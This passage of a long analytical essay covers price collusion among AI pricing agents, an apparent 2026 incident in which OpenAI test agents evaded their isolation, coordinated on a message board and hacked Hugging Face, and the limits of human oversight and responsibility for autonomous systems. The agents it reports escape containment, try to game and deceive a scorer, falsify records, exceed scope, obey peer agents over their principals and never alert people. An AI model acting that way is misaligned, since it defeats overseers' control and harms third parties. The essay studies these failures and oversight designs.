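Most of this fits the theory of punishment. A price war is a weaker threat to a seller that puts little weight on future profits, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to start one. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference to the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers did better than two, which the simple theory would not predict, although they took longer to settle.

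Lee's results give less reason to expect that mixing models prevents collusion. Lee had cheap models from four companies sell in the four-seller market, in every combination of one model, two models or all four. Sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring when all of them were Claude, 72% when all were Gemini and 24% when all were DeepSeek. Mixed markets were on average about as collusive as uniform ones, and only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, tended to become more collusive, while markets that included Claude, which lowered its price after its rivals did, became less so.

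Left to themselves, the GPT sellers in Lee's experiment drifted to prices above the monopoly level and earned no more than they would have by competing. In most pricing experiments the sellers' principals gain at the customers' expense, even if they never asked for it, but here the customers paid more and nobody gained.

Keppo and colleagues found that collusion was weak with four sellers and nearly disappeared with five, but Lee's four Claude sellers kept most of a monopolist's extra profit. A regulator therefore learns little from counting sellers or the brands of software they use. Differences in patience and data seem to matter more, at least in the laboratory, because they interfere with the punishment of price cuts. But punishment can't be the whole explanation, because in Lee's mixed markets, once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new price cuts and prices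 stayed high anyway. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit.

How a company sets up its pricing agents also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high if they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and changed their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved toward competition when they played against each other. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions would miss these differences in setup.

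### How isolated agents formed a group

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated without anyone arranging it, but they did so by talking to each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct the week from 7 to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

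OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, intending each to work alone. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. In some tasks, the flaw could not lead to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

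On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task got around the controls that isolated it and posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents soon divided the work. The agent that started the board had little of its computing allowance left, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger allowance. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer. Agents also invented rules that let one of them claim ownership of a shared job, ask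 the rest to hold, or veto a plan.

The rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its files after it had asked everyone to wait. The group had formed through unwanted cooperation, but it also had miscoordination and conflict.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by handing in those flags. But they had concluded from the published description of the test that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, yet the agents spent days, and most of their effort, looking for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The false belief spread through the board along with everything else, and no agent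 seems to have corrected it.

### Why agents joined and what they gave up

The investigators examined 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour. Of these, 97 had shown an interest in the scorer, 89 had hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 had mentioned helping their peers or the group. An AI model classified the motives, and an agent could have more than one. Still, most agents apparently expected to benefit themselves, so the group did not need much selflessness to grow.

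Some agents nevertheless gave up their own tasks. Certain experiments could show the group how the scorer behaved but would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them. The coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers, often agents that had little allowance left or had already seen a flag and so expected to fail. One volunteer was told to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another hesitated, and a fellow agent argued that the result would save hundreds of others.

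How much of this counts as sacrifice is unclear. A volunteer that expected to fail anyway gave up very little, as one reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But at least one agent went along despite a very large remaining allowance. The agent that first proposed this kind of experiment dropped its own at the last minute because it judged the risk to its task too high.

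Agents also took instructions from one another. In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent, unknown to the first and with no authority over it, then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent accepted this in place of its principal's authorisation and carried on.

Most agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One noted this and continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The investigators searched the records and found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a person, but none did.

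Agents could also use the board to restrain each other. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from an account the agents had broken into, and asked the others for their consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent dropped it as readily as other agents obeyed their peers' commands.

OpenAI describes communication between agents as "not problematic behavior on its own", and it trains its models to share out work through an approved channel. The team that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could hardly have worked together without communicating. But OpenAI thinks unauthorised communication probably spread from that training. In rare cases, models in training improvised other channels when the approved one was switched off, and the training reinforced this behaviour. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication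 stayed about level, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

That is a sensible response to the July incident, where the agents had no permission to communicate. But it would not stop pricing agents from coordinating, because they need only the prices that every customer can see.

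### How reliable the account is

The investigators had six days at OpenAI. They read the main message board and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential details. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and their remit did not cover how training led it to behave this way.

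The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents on the board. These assistants made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators can't rule out that some of the assistants lied. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified while practising ways to deceive the scorer. The falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

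The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and what to leave out, though they stand by their conclusions. The account of the main events is fairly reliable because OpenAI's own report and the agents' messages support it, but the counts of motives are much less reliable.

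### What a single agent could have done

In the two-shop market, prices stay high only if both shops keep them high. If one shop charges $1.93 while the other stays at $1.47, the first shop's profit falls from $22.30 to $11.80, so it would soon lower its price. The harm to customers comes entirely from how the sellers respond to each other. The German study fits this, since margins did not rise when only one station had the software. Each pricing agent stays within its scope, which is to set prices, so someone who examined either agent alone might find nothing wrong with it.

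In the Hugging Face incident, much of the misconduct did not depend on the group. OpenAI describes an agent in training that had to give a social media post a particular time stamp. The website offered no way to do this, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Both agents acted without a partner, and the agent that entered the Australian Medicare portal in June apparently didn't need one either.

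During the attack, one agent found the first working passwords for Hugging Face and then the first way to extract data from its servers. But it was following up a request on the board, and hundreds of other agents used what it found within hours. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, however long it ran. The board kept work going after individual agents had stopped. It also gave agents a reason to run experiments that would end their own chances, because others could still use the results.

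Some of the group's achievements may reflect its size, because 1,200 agents can do more work than one. Anthropic compared agents working together with agents working separately when it searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. A team of 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws, while the separate agents found 21. The team used about four times as much computing, and roughly half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. After allowing for both differences, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally productive. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so cooperation had a clearer effect on which flaws the agents found than on how many.

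Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that coordination helps more in a real attack, where attackers have to combine weaknesses in different places before defenders react. That seems plausible, but the incident can't confirm it, because nobody ran the same attack with the same computing power but without the board.

It is also unclear whether the group made its members behave worse. Anderson thinks it probably did, since agents cited their peers as a reason to continue. But an agent was unlikely to discover the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had started, and probably among the least scrupulous. The fact that over 90% of those on the board joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary agent would do if it came across such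 a group. The agent that stopped until it read "GO" is better evidence of influence, but it is only one case.

Research on groups in general has produced mixed results. Anderson cites one study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, and another proving that a group can resist correction even if each member would accept it. A third study, of how bad ideas spread from agent to agent, found that the risk is easy to reduce for now.

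### Experiments on whole groups

To measure the board's own effect, researchers would need to randomize which agents see one. They could give the same model the same impossible tasks and the same total computing, in a sealed environment with imitation targets. Some agents would work alone, some would get a board with only technical findings, and some would get a board where peers also urged them on. If agents overstepped equally often in all three conditions, the group would have added speed and reach but no bad influence. If they overstepped more only when peers urged them on, OpenAI's plan to teach models to distrust such messages would address the right problem. Researchers could also fill a board with agents that refuse, which ought to improve the behavior of a model that reasons "peers doing it."

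These experiments would need many separate groups. Agents on one board read the same messages and copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent. The July incident is therefore closer to a single observation than to 1,200. Twenty boards with 50 agents each would reveal more about how groups usually develop than one board with 1,000. Anderson notes that developers' published safety tests still hardly measure groups.

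Researchers can already run pricing experiments cheaply in the laboratory, since Garra's whole set cost about $100, but they lack evidence from real shops. Competition authorities could require sellers to report which pricing software they use, when they adopted it and what data it sees. Economists could then repeat the German study without having to guess which sellers had adopted which software. They could also check whether prices are lower where rivals use different software, a question on which the evidence from Lee and from Keppo and colleagues conflicts.

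A few willing shops could also cut their prices on randomly chosen days and record how rivals' software reacts. A reaction alone would prove little, because competing shops also lower their prices when a rival does. Researchers would have to know the rivals' costs well enough to tell whether the rivals had cut prices further than was profitable that day, and whether prices then climbed back to a level that competition could not explain.

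## Can human supervisors keep control?

Approval steps, audits and emergency switches rely on a person who will notice trouble and stop it. That person needs information about what the system is doing, the competence to judge it, enough time to act, and the power to intervene. Control can fail if any of these is missing. The controller at Überlingen had the authority to separate the two aircraft, but he noticed the conflict less than a minute before they collided. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites an AI safety researcher who saw the problem and had time to object, but could not stop the agent by instructing it. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop.

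### Tracking and tracing

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without saying exactly what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a definition that also covers cars and other machines. They begin by rejecting the idea that it is enough to have a person "in the loop". Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but controls very little. In their view, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions:

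- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and to understand that others may hold that person responsible for its effects.

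Both conditions come from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people control an action when it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man who sees someone hurt in the street may know he ought to help and still be unable to go outside. His way of deciding doesn't respond well enough to a reason he accepts.

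A system can get every answer right and still fail the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, but a supervisor who checked only its answers would have had no reason to worry until it mislabeled such a photograph.

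Tracing can fail even when everyone means well, because there may be nobody who both understands a weapon and expects to answer for what it does. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

On this account, control does not require a person to approve each action. If a driverless car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can keep it under control by giving it a separate lane. This account conflicts with Peter Asaro's view that a person must decide on each attack. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the weapons of 2018 could not meet their conditions for control on an open battlefield.

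The definition leaves open whose reasons count. A commander might knowingly use a crude weapon for an unlawful attack, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the weapon was under control, because it did what the commander wanted. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the opposing view, that a system must respond to good reasons and not just to whatever reasons its principal has. The first view seems better as an account of control, since people can control a machine and use it to commit a crime. But on that view, control alone doesn't make a system safe for other people.

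*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also points out that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly but fail to track the more distant ones. A purchasing agent might buy rice whenever the shopkeeper asks for it, yet those orders could gradually tie her to a wholesaler she would never have chosen. She could approve every order without noticing the problem.

### What automation leaves to people

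*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why it is hard for human supervisors to stay competent. The paper is mainly about industrial plants where machines handled normal running and operators stood by for emergencies. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left people with the rest. Operators therefore had to take over at the hardest moments, without the daily practice that would have prepared them.

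Physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a machine do the work, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. Operators also usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

A human supervisor also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would often arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has to act before they have learned what the plant is doing.

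Watching for trouble is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites studies which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The safety driver in a test car like Uber's has much the same job. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

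The machine can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. For example, as wholesalers stop delivering, a purchasing agent might keep switching to others without telling the shopkeeper, who then learns of the shortage only when the last wholesaler runs out of stock.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

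She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Otherwise, the remedy depends on how fast a failure develops. If it takes several minutes, a person may have time to work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. Operators should also practise, by running the plant by hand for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they have the least experience of failure.

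Many software agents are easier to supervise than a chemical plant, because a shop's order can wait until morning without danger. The loss of skill is harder to avoid. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. A shopkeeper who did her own buying for twenty years can probably recognise a bad order, but a successor who has only ever approved an agent's orders may not. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the risk with agents that ask for help lies in the handoff to a person.

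### An experiment with permission prompts

In August 2026 Yan tested how well ordinary people supervise an agent. The 113 participants were American residents who did not work in software. Each oversaw the same simulated day, in which the agent handled email, a trip to the airport and some paperwork. The agent tried to take 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages, went beyond the tasks.

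One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and referred some to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | People | Excess actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
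|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI review first | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People who had to approve every action blocked the most unrequested actions, but they still let through four in ten. After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer than this group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked 14.5 points fewer than the AI-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

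The rules did little because most of them only told the assistant to ask, which was the option participants chose for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an excess action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action and 46% in the AI-review group. Some of that gap could arise because people who chose "never" didn't see the prompts, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the rule-writers also blocked fewer actions overall, even counting those stopped by "never" rules.

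Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, approval rates were still 32%, 40% and 61% respectively. Rule-writers also approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that they had said, before the day began, the assistant should never take.

The simulation took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk, so people may have been more careless than they would be at home. But 11 minutes is hardly long enough for them to tire of the prompts. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

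### When a person makes the result worse

A supervisor can also overrule a system that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks scored in different ways. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

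The loss came from tasks in which people chose between set options, where the combination did 0.27 worse. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did 0.19 better, but with only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance.

It mattered more who was better at the task to begin with. If people were better alone, adding AI produced a gain of 0.46 over their own performance. If the AI was better alone, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54. One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks:

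| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task know when to trust the AI's answer over their own. People who are worse at the task than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The same team has since built a review that AI agents keep up to date, and *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results for generative AI as of October. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 better than people alone. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The margins of error overlap with the earlier estimate, so the loss has not clearly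 grown, but better AI has not removed it. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't establish the cause.

This is an argument against having a person second-guess every decision of a more accurate system. It is a weaker argument against supervisors in general, because the experiments measured average performance, while a supervisor is often there to prevent a rare disaster. In the hotel-review task, involving a person added about 40 errors per 1,000 decisions. If that person also prevented one disaster per 1,000 decisions, involving them would be worthwhile whenever a disaster did more harm than 40 ordinary errors. An experiment with a few hundred harmless decisions can't show whether people prevent such disasters. The scores are also meaningful only if the AI is working toward the right goal, which is one of the things a supervisor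 is supposed to check.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each taking 60 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. The reviewing time needed each hour is

1,000 × 60 × 30 seconds = 1,800,000 seconds = 500 hours.

The company would need 500 people reviewing without a break, or one for every two agents. If the agents ran day and night, it would need 1,500 people in three shifts. The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action took only about eight seconds over each one. At that pace the company would still need about 130 reviewers at any moment, and they might let through as much as the participants did.

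Sampling reduces the work in proportion to the share of actions read, so five people are enough to review a random 1%. If an agent does something *k* times, the chance that they see it at least once is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 95% for misbehavior that occurs 300 times, but only 1% for a single disastrous action, which they would probably see only after it had happened. Sampling can therefore measure how often agents misbehave, but it can't replace a check on actions that must not happen even once.

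The company could instead review every irreversible action and let the others through. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions by outside developers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the company would need four people to review 480 actions an hour. It would also need a way to identify those actions. Yan built a classifier that sorted software tools by their consequences, but it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. With the same error rate, about 67 irreversible actions an hour would go through without review.

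Making actions reversible gives supervisors more time to correct mistakes. Yan suggests a short countdown during which a user can cancel an action, or a chance to undo it afterwards. Somebody still has to notice the mistake. If everything the company's 1,000 agents did could be undone for 24 hours, 1.44 million actions would be open to correction at any moment. Some effects also can't be undone. A stranger who has read a private message still knows what it said, and a wholesaler may have already turned away another customer before an order is cancelled.

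An AI reviewer can read everything. In Yan's experiment, the model that reviewed actions referred all seven excess ones to the participants, along with three of the 11 that the tasks required. If the software had refused every action the model flagged, it would have blocked all the excess ones, but also the three required ones. Instead, the participants decided, and they approved 46% of the excess actions. The human step weakened the protection in this case, and it may also have done so in Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode.

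But 18 scripted actions are an easy test. When Yan ran the separate tool classifier ten times on each of ten difficult tools, it gave five of them different labels from run to run for the kind of action they performed. Sending uncertain cases to a person caught only a few of the errors, because the classifier was often confident when it was wrong. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots. Bainbridge's question about who notices a broken alarm also applies to AI reviewers.

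AI can therefore do most of the reading that people would otherwise do, but the tracing condition still requires a person who understands both the agents and the AI that reviews them. In the most promising arrangement, an AI reviewer would check every action, stop the clearly forbidden ones and hold the irreversible ones for a person to review. People would also check a sample of the actions it let through to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

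### Taking freedom back

A supervisor may have the power to stop a system but depend on it too heavily to use that power. If a shopkeeper has replaced her buyer with an autonomous agent and no longer knows the wholesalers, switching off the agent will leave her with empty shelves.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that whole societies could also lose control, even if no AI system tries to seize power. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because both need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, people would lose that influence, and voting might not make up for the loss. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable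 to them.

Competition would make it hard to turn back. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that kept people in charge of its defences might fear falling behind its rivals. People would also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make the replacement harder to reverse. This would be the loss of practice Bainbridge described, but across a whole economy. One institution can't necessarily rescue another, either. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but the state would then no longer depend on its citizens, while they would rely on it for their income.

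*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written in reply, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies, so the income from AI would go to human shareholders, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned for themselves. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to stop before they lost control, and honest AI advisers could warn them. On this view, the real dangers are AI systems with bad goals and a small group of people with too much power. The notes add that handing decisions to trustworthy AI could be good, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

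Owners might have less control than this reply assumes, because property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Formal authority can also outlast real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how the government spends them.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe forces that push society toward disempowerment but leave out those that would push back, such as protest, political movements and open conflict. People who expect AI systems to become indispensable might resist long before that happens, and the transition could then stall, reverse or turn violent. This possibility makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed or that people would end up with more control.

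The disagreement depends largely on whether warning signs would appear before dependence on the systems became too hard to undo. Early withdrawal is feasible, as when Cruise stopped running its driverless cars in 2023, before any city relied on them. Withdrawing agents from a payment system would be much harder after the staff who once ran it had retired. Advocates of waiting need some reason to think that withdrawal will still be possible when the warning signs appear.

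### Testing the supervisors

The most direct test would be for a company to insert harmless imitations of dangerous actions into its approval queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The imitations would have to be rare, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a machine whose failure rate was artificially raised. To tell a 90% catch rate from an 80% one, researchers would need about 200 imitations under each arrangement. With one imitation per 1,000 actions and 30 seconds per review, each arrangement would take about 1,670 hours of reviewing, or a month's work for ten people.

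Researchers could randomly assign reviewers to different numbers of prompts an hour, and compare people alone, an AI reviewer alone and the two together. If the AI reviewer alone caught as many dangerous actions as the combination, human review would add little safety, and the reason to keep it would be accountability. If people caught rare errors that the AI missed, they would be worth keeping even if they made the average result slightly worse. Researchers could repeat the test every few months with people who no longer did the work by hand, to measure how fast their judgement declined.

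Asking supervisors whether they felt in control would not be enough. Yan's participants reported high control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) takes a better approach to partly automated cars by combining drivers' reports with measurements of their behaviour. Hsu and colleagues would treat a bank's claim that people supervise an agent as false if its logs showed reflexive approvals. A fast approval is not always reflexive, since a quick yes to a milk order may be sensible, but planted errors would show whether reviewers were reading what they approved.

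Dependence requires a different test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much money AI systems spend unsupervised and what share of major corporate decisions they make. Hospitals, banks and government offices could also hold drills in which they switch off their agents for a day, with a backup ready, and record how much of their work they can still do. If that amount fell each year, they would be losing the practical ability to take back the agents' freedom, even if they kept the legal right.

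## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm?

When nobody stops a system in time, the people it hurts may want compensation, an explanation or someone to blame. For ordinary machines, law and custom have mostly settled who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias gives the example of a candle. If it burns normally and sets fire to a house, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle is supposed to do and whoever lights one takes control of it. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

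Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines upset this arrangement because they change their own rules after leaving the factory. Suppose an office lift learns from how people use it and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting and his company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias therefore thinks it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, and the building's operators had no more control over the lift than the manufacturer did.

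### The argument for a responsibility gap

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over what caused it, which includes being able to foresee it.
2. If a system learns from experience and chooses its own actions, neither its makers nor its users can foresee or control what it does in a particular case.
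3. So no person is responsible when such a system does harm.
4. The system isn't responsible either, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the people it kills.
7. So it is wrong to fight with weapons of this kind.

Matthias argues that a responsibility gap exists, while Sparrow makes the claims about punishment and war. Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It detects that they are surrendering, but kills them because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. Even if they didn't, Sparrow thinks that blaming them for the choices of a system that learns would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

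The commander is a more obvious candidate. Armies already hold officers responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply. But if a weapon chooses its own targets, he argues, the commander's order no longer determines whom it kills. To punish the machine instead, he says, we would have to make it suffer in such a way that we would feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so an army that sent it into battle would again be risking a soldier's life.

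Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but don't understand them well enough to be fully responsible. The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under 15 and using them to fight, without having to prove that he controlled each shot. Sparrow could answer that the crime was using the children, which leaves open who was responsible for the killings. But if using a weapon that nobody can control were also a crime, someone could be tried for using it.

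### Four kinds of gap

The argument is about blame, and blame is only part of what people want after a harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four things that can go missing:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | An avoidable car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
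| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their own decision to the people it affects | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | A government agency that relies on a private company's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and can and want to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of a system |

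Only active responsibility concerns the time before the harm. It may also matter most to future victims, since engineers who take the duty seriously will cause fewer harms. Compensation isn't listed separately, although Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count it among the purposes of blame. It is worth separating because an insurer can pay a victim even when no one has done wrong.

AI may even make some decisions in war easier to explain. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that soldiers' decisions under fire have always been opaque, shaped by fear, memory and lack of time, whereas a machine can record what information it considered and which options it rejected. Investigators could use that record to hold a commander to account. This would help public accountability, as long as the record is accurate and the army releases it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident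 falsified some of their own records, so an army would need logs that its weapons can't edit.

### Whether commanders and makers lack control

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) answers Sparrow's question about a weapon that kills the wrong person by arguing that the commander had control, because she could have left it switched off. She doesn't need to control the details. Suppose a man sets off a device that will kill one of two people at random. He can't control which of them dies, but he controls whether anyone does, and nobody would excuse him.

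That reply deals with control better than with foresight. The man with the device knows that someone will die, whereas a commander may have good reason to think her weapon is safe, perhaps because it never attacked a surrendering soldier in years of testing. She controls whether it flies, but if it then bombs prisoners, she may be no more to blame than a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail.

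Matthias's argument has a similar weakness. Because nobody can predict the particular error, he concludes that nobody can foresee the harm. A shopkeeper can't tell which of her purchasing agent's orders will be wrong, but she may know roughly how many will be. If she knows this and lets it sign a large contract unchecked, she has taken a risk she understood. The responsibility gap is therefore limited to harms of a kind that nobody had reason to expect, or whose risk was low enough to be worth taking.

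Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, conclude that there are no responsibility gaps. Either a harm is blameless, like other accidents, or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. In their view, the main question is whether people have built the machine so that its risks are morally acceptable. Matthias already accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. But he worries that such cases will become common as people come to depend on learning machines.

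Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but says that "we need not be too concerned about them". He argues that anyone who was careless, reckless or malicious is still to blame for what an autonomous system does, so makers and users still have a reason to take care. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that this is incoherent. Responsibility is good, so its absence is bad by definition, and an untroubling gap makes no more sense than an untroubling calamity. Champagne adds that nobody can be careless about the choices of a truly autonomous robot, because only the robot causes them.

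Champagne's point about meaning is weak because something can be bad by definition and still be rare or minor. The point about causes would matter more if such robots existed, but Champagne says nobody has built one yet. Königs has the better argument for the systems people use now, because a developer who can't predict every action of a software agent can still choose what to test and which permissions to withhold.

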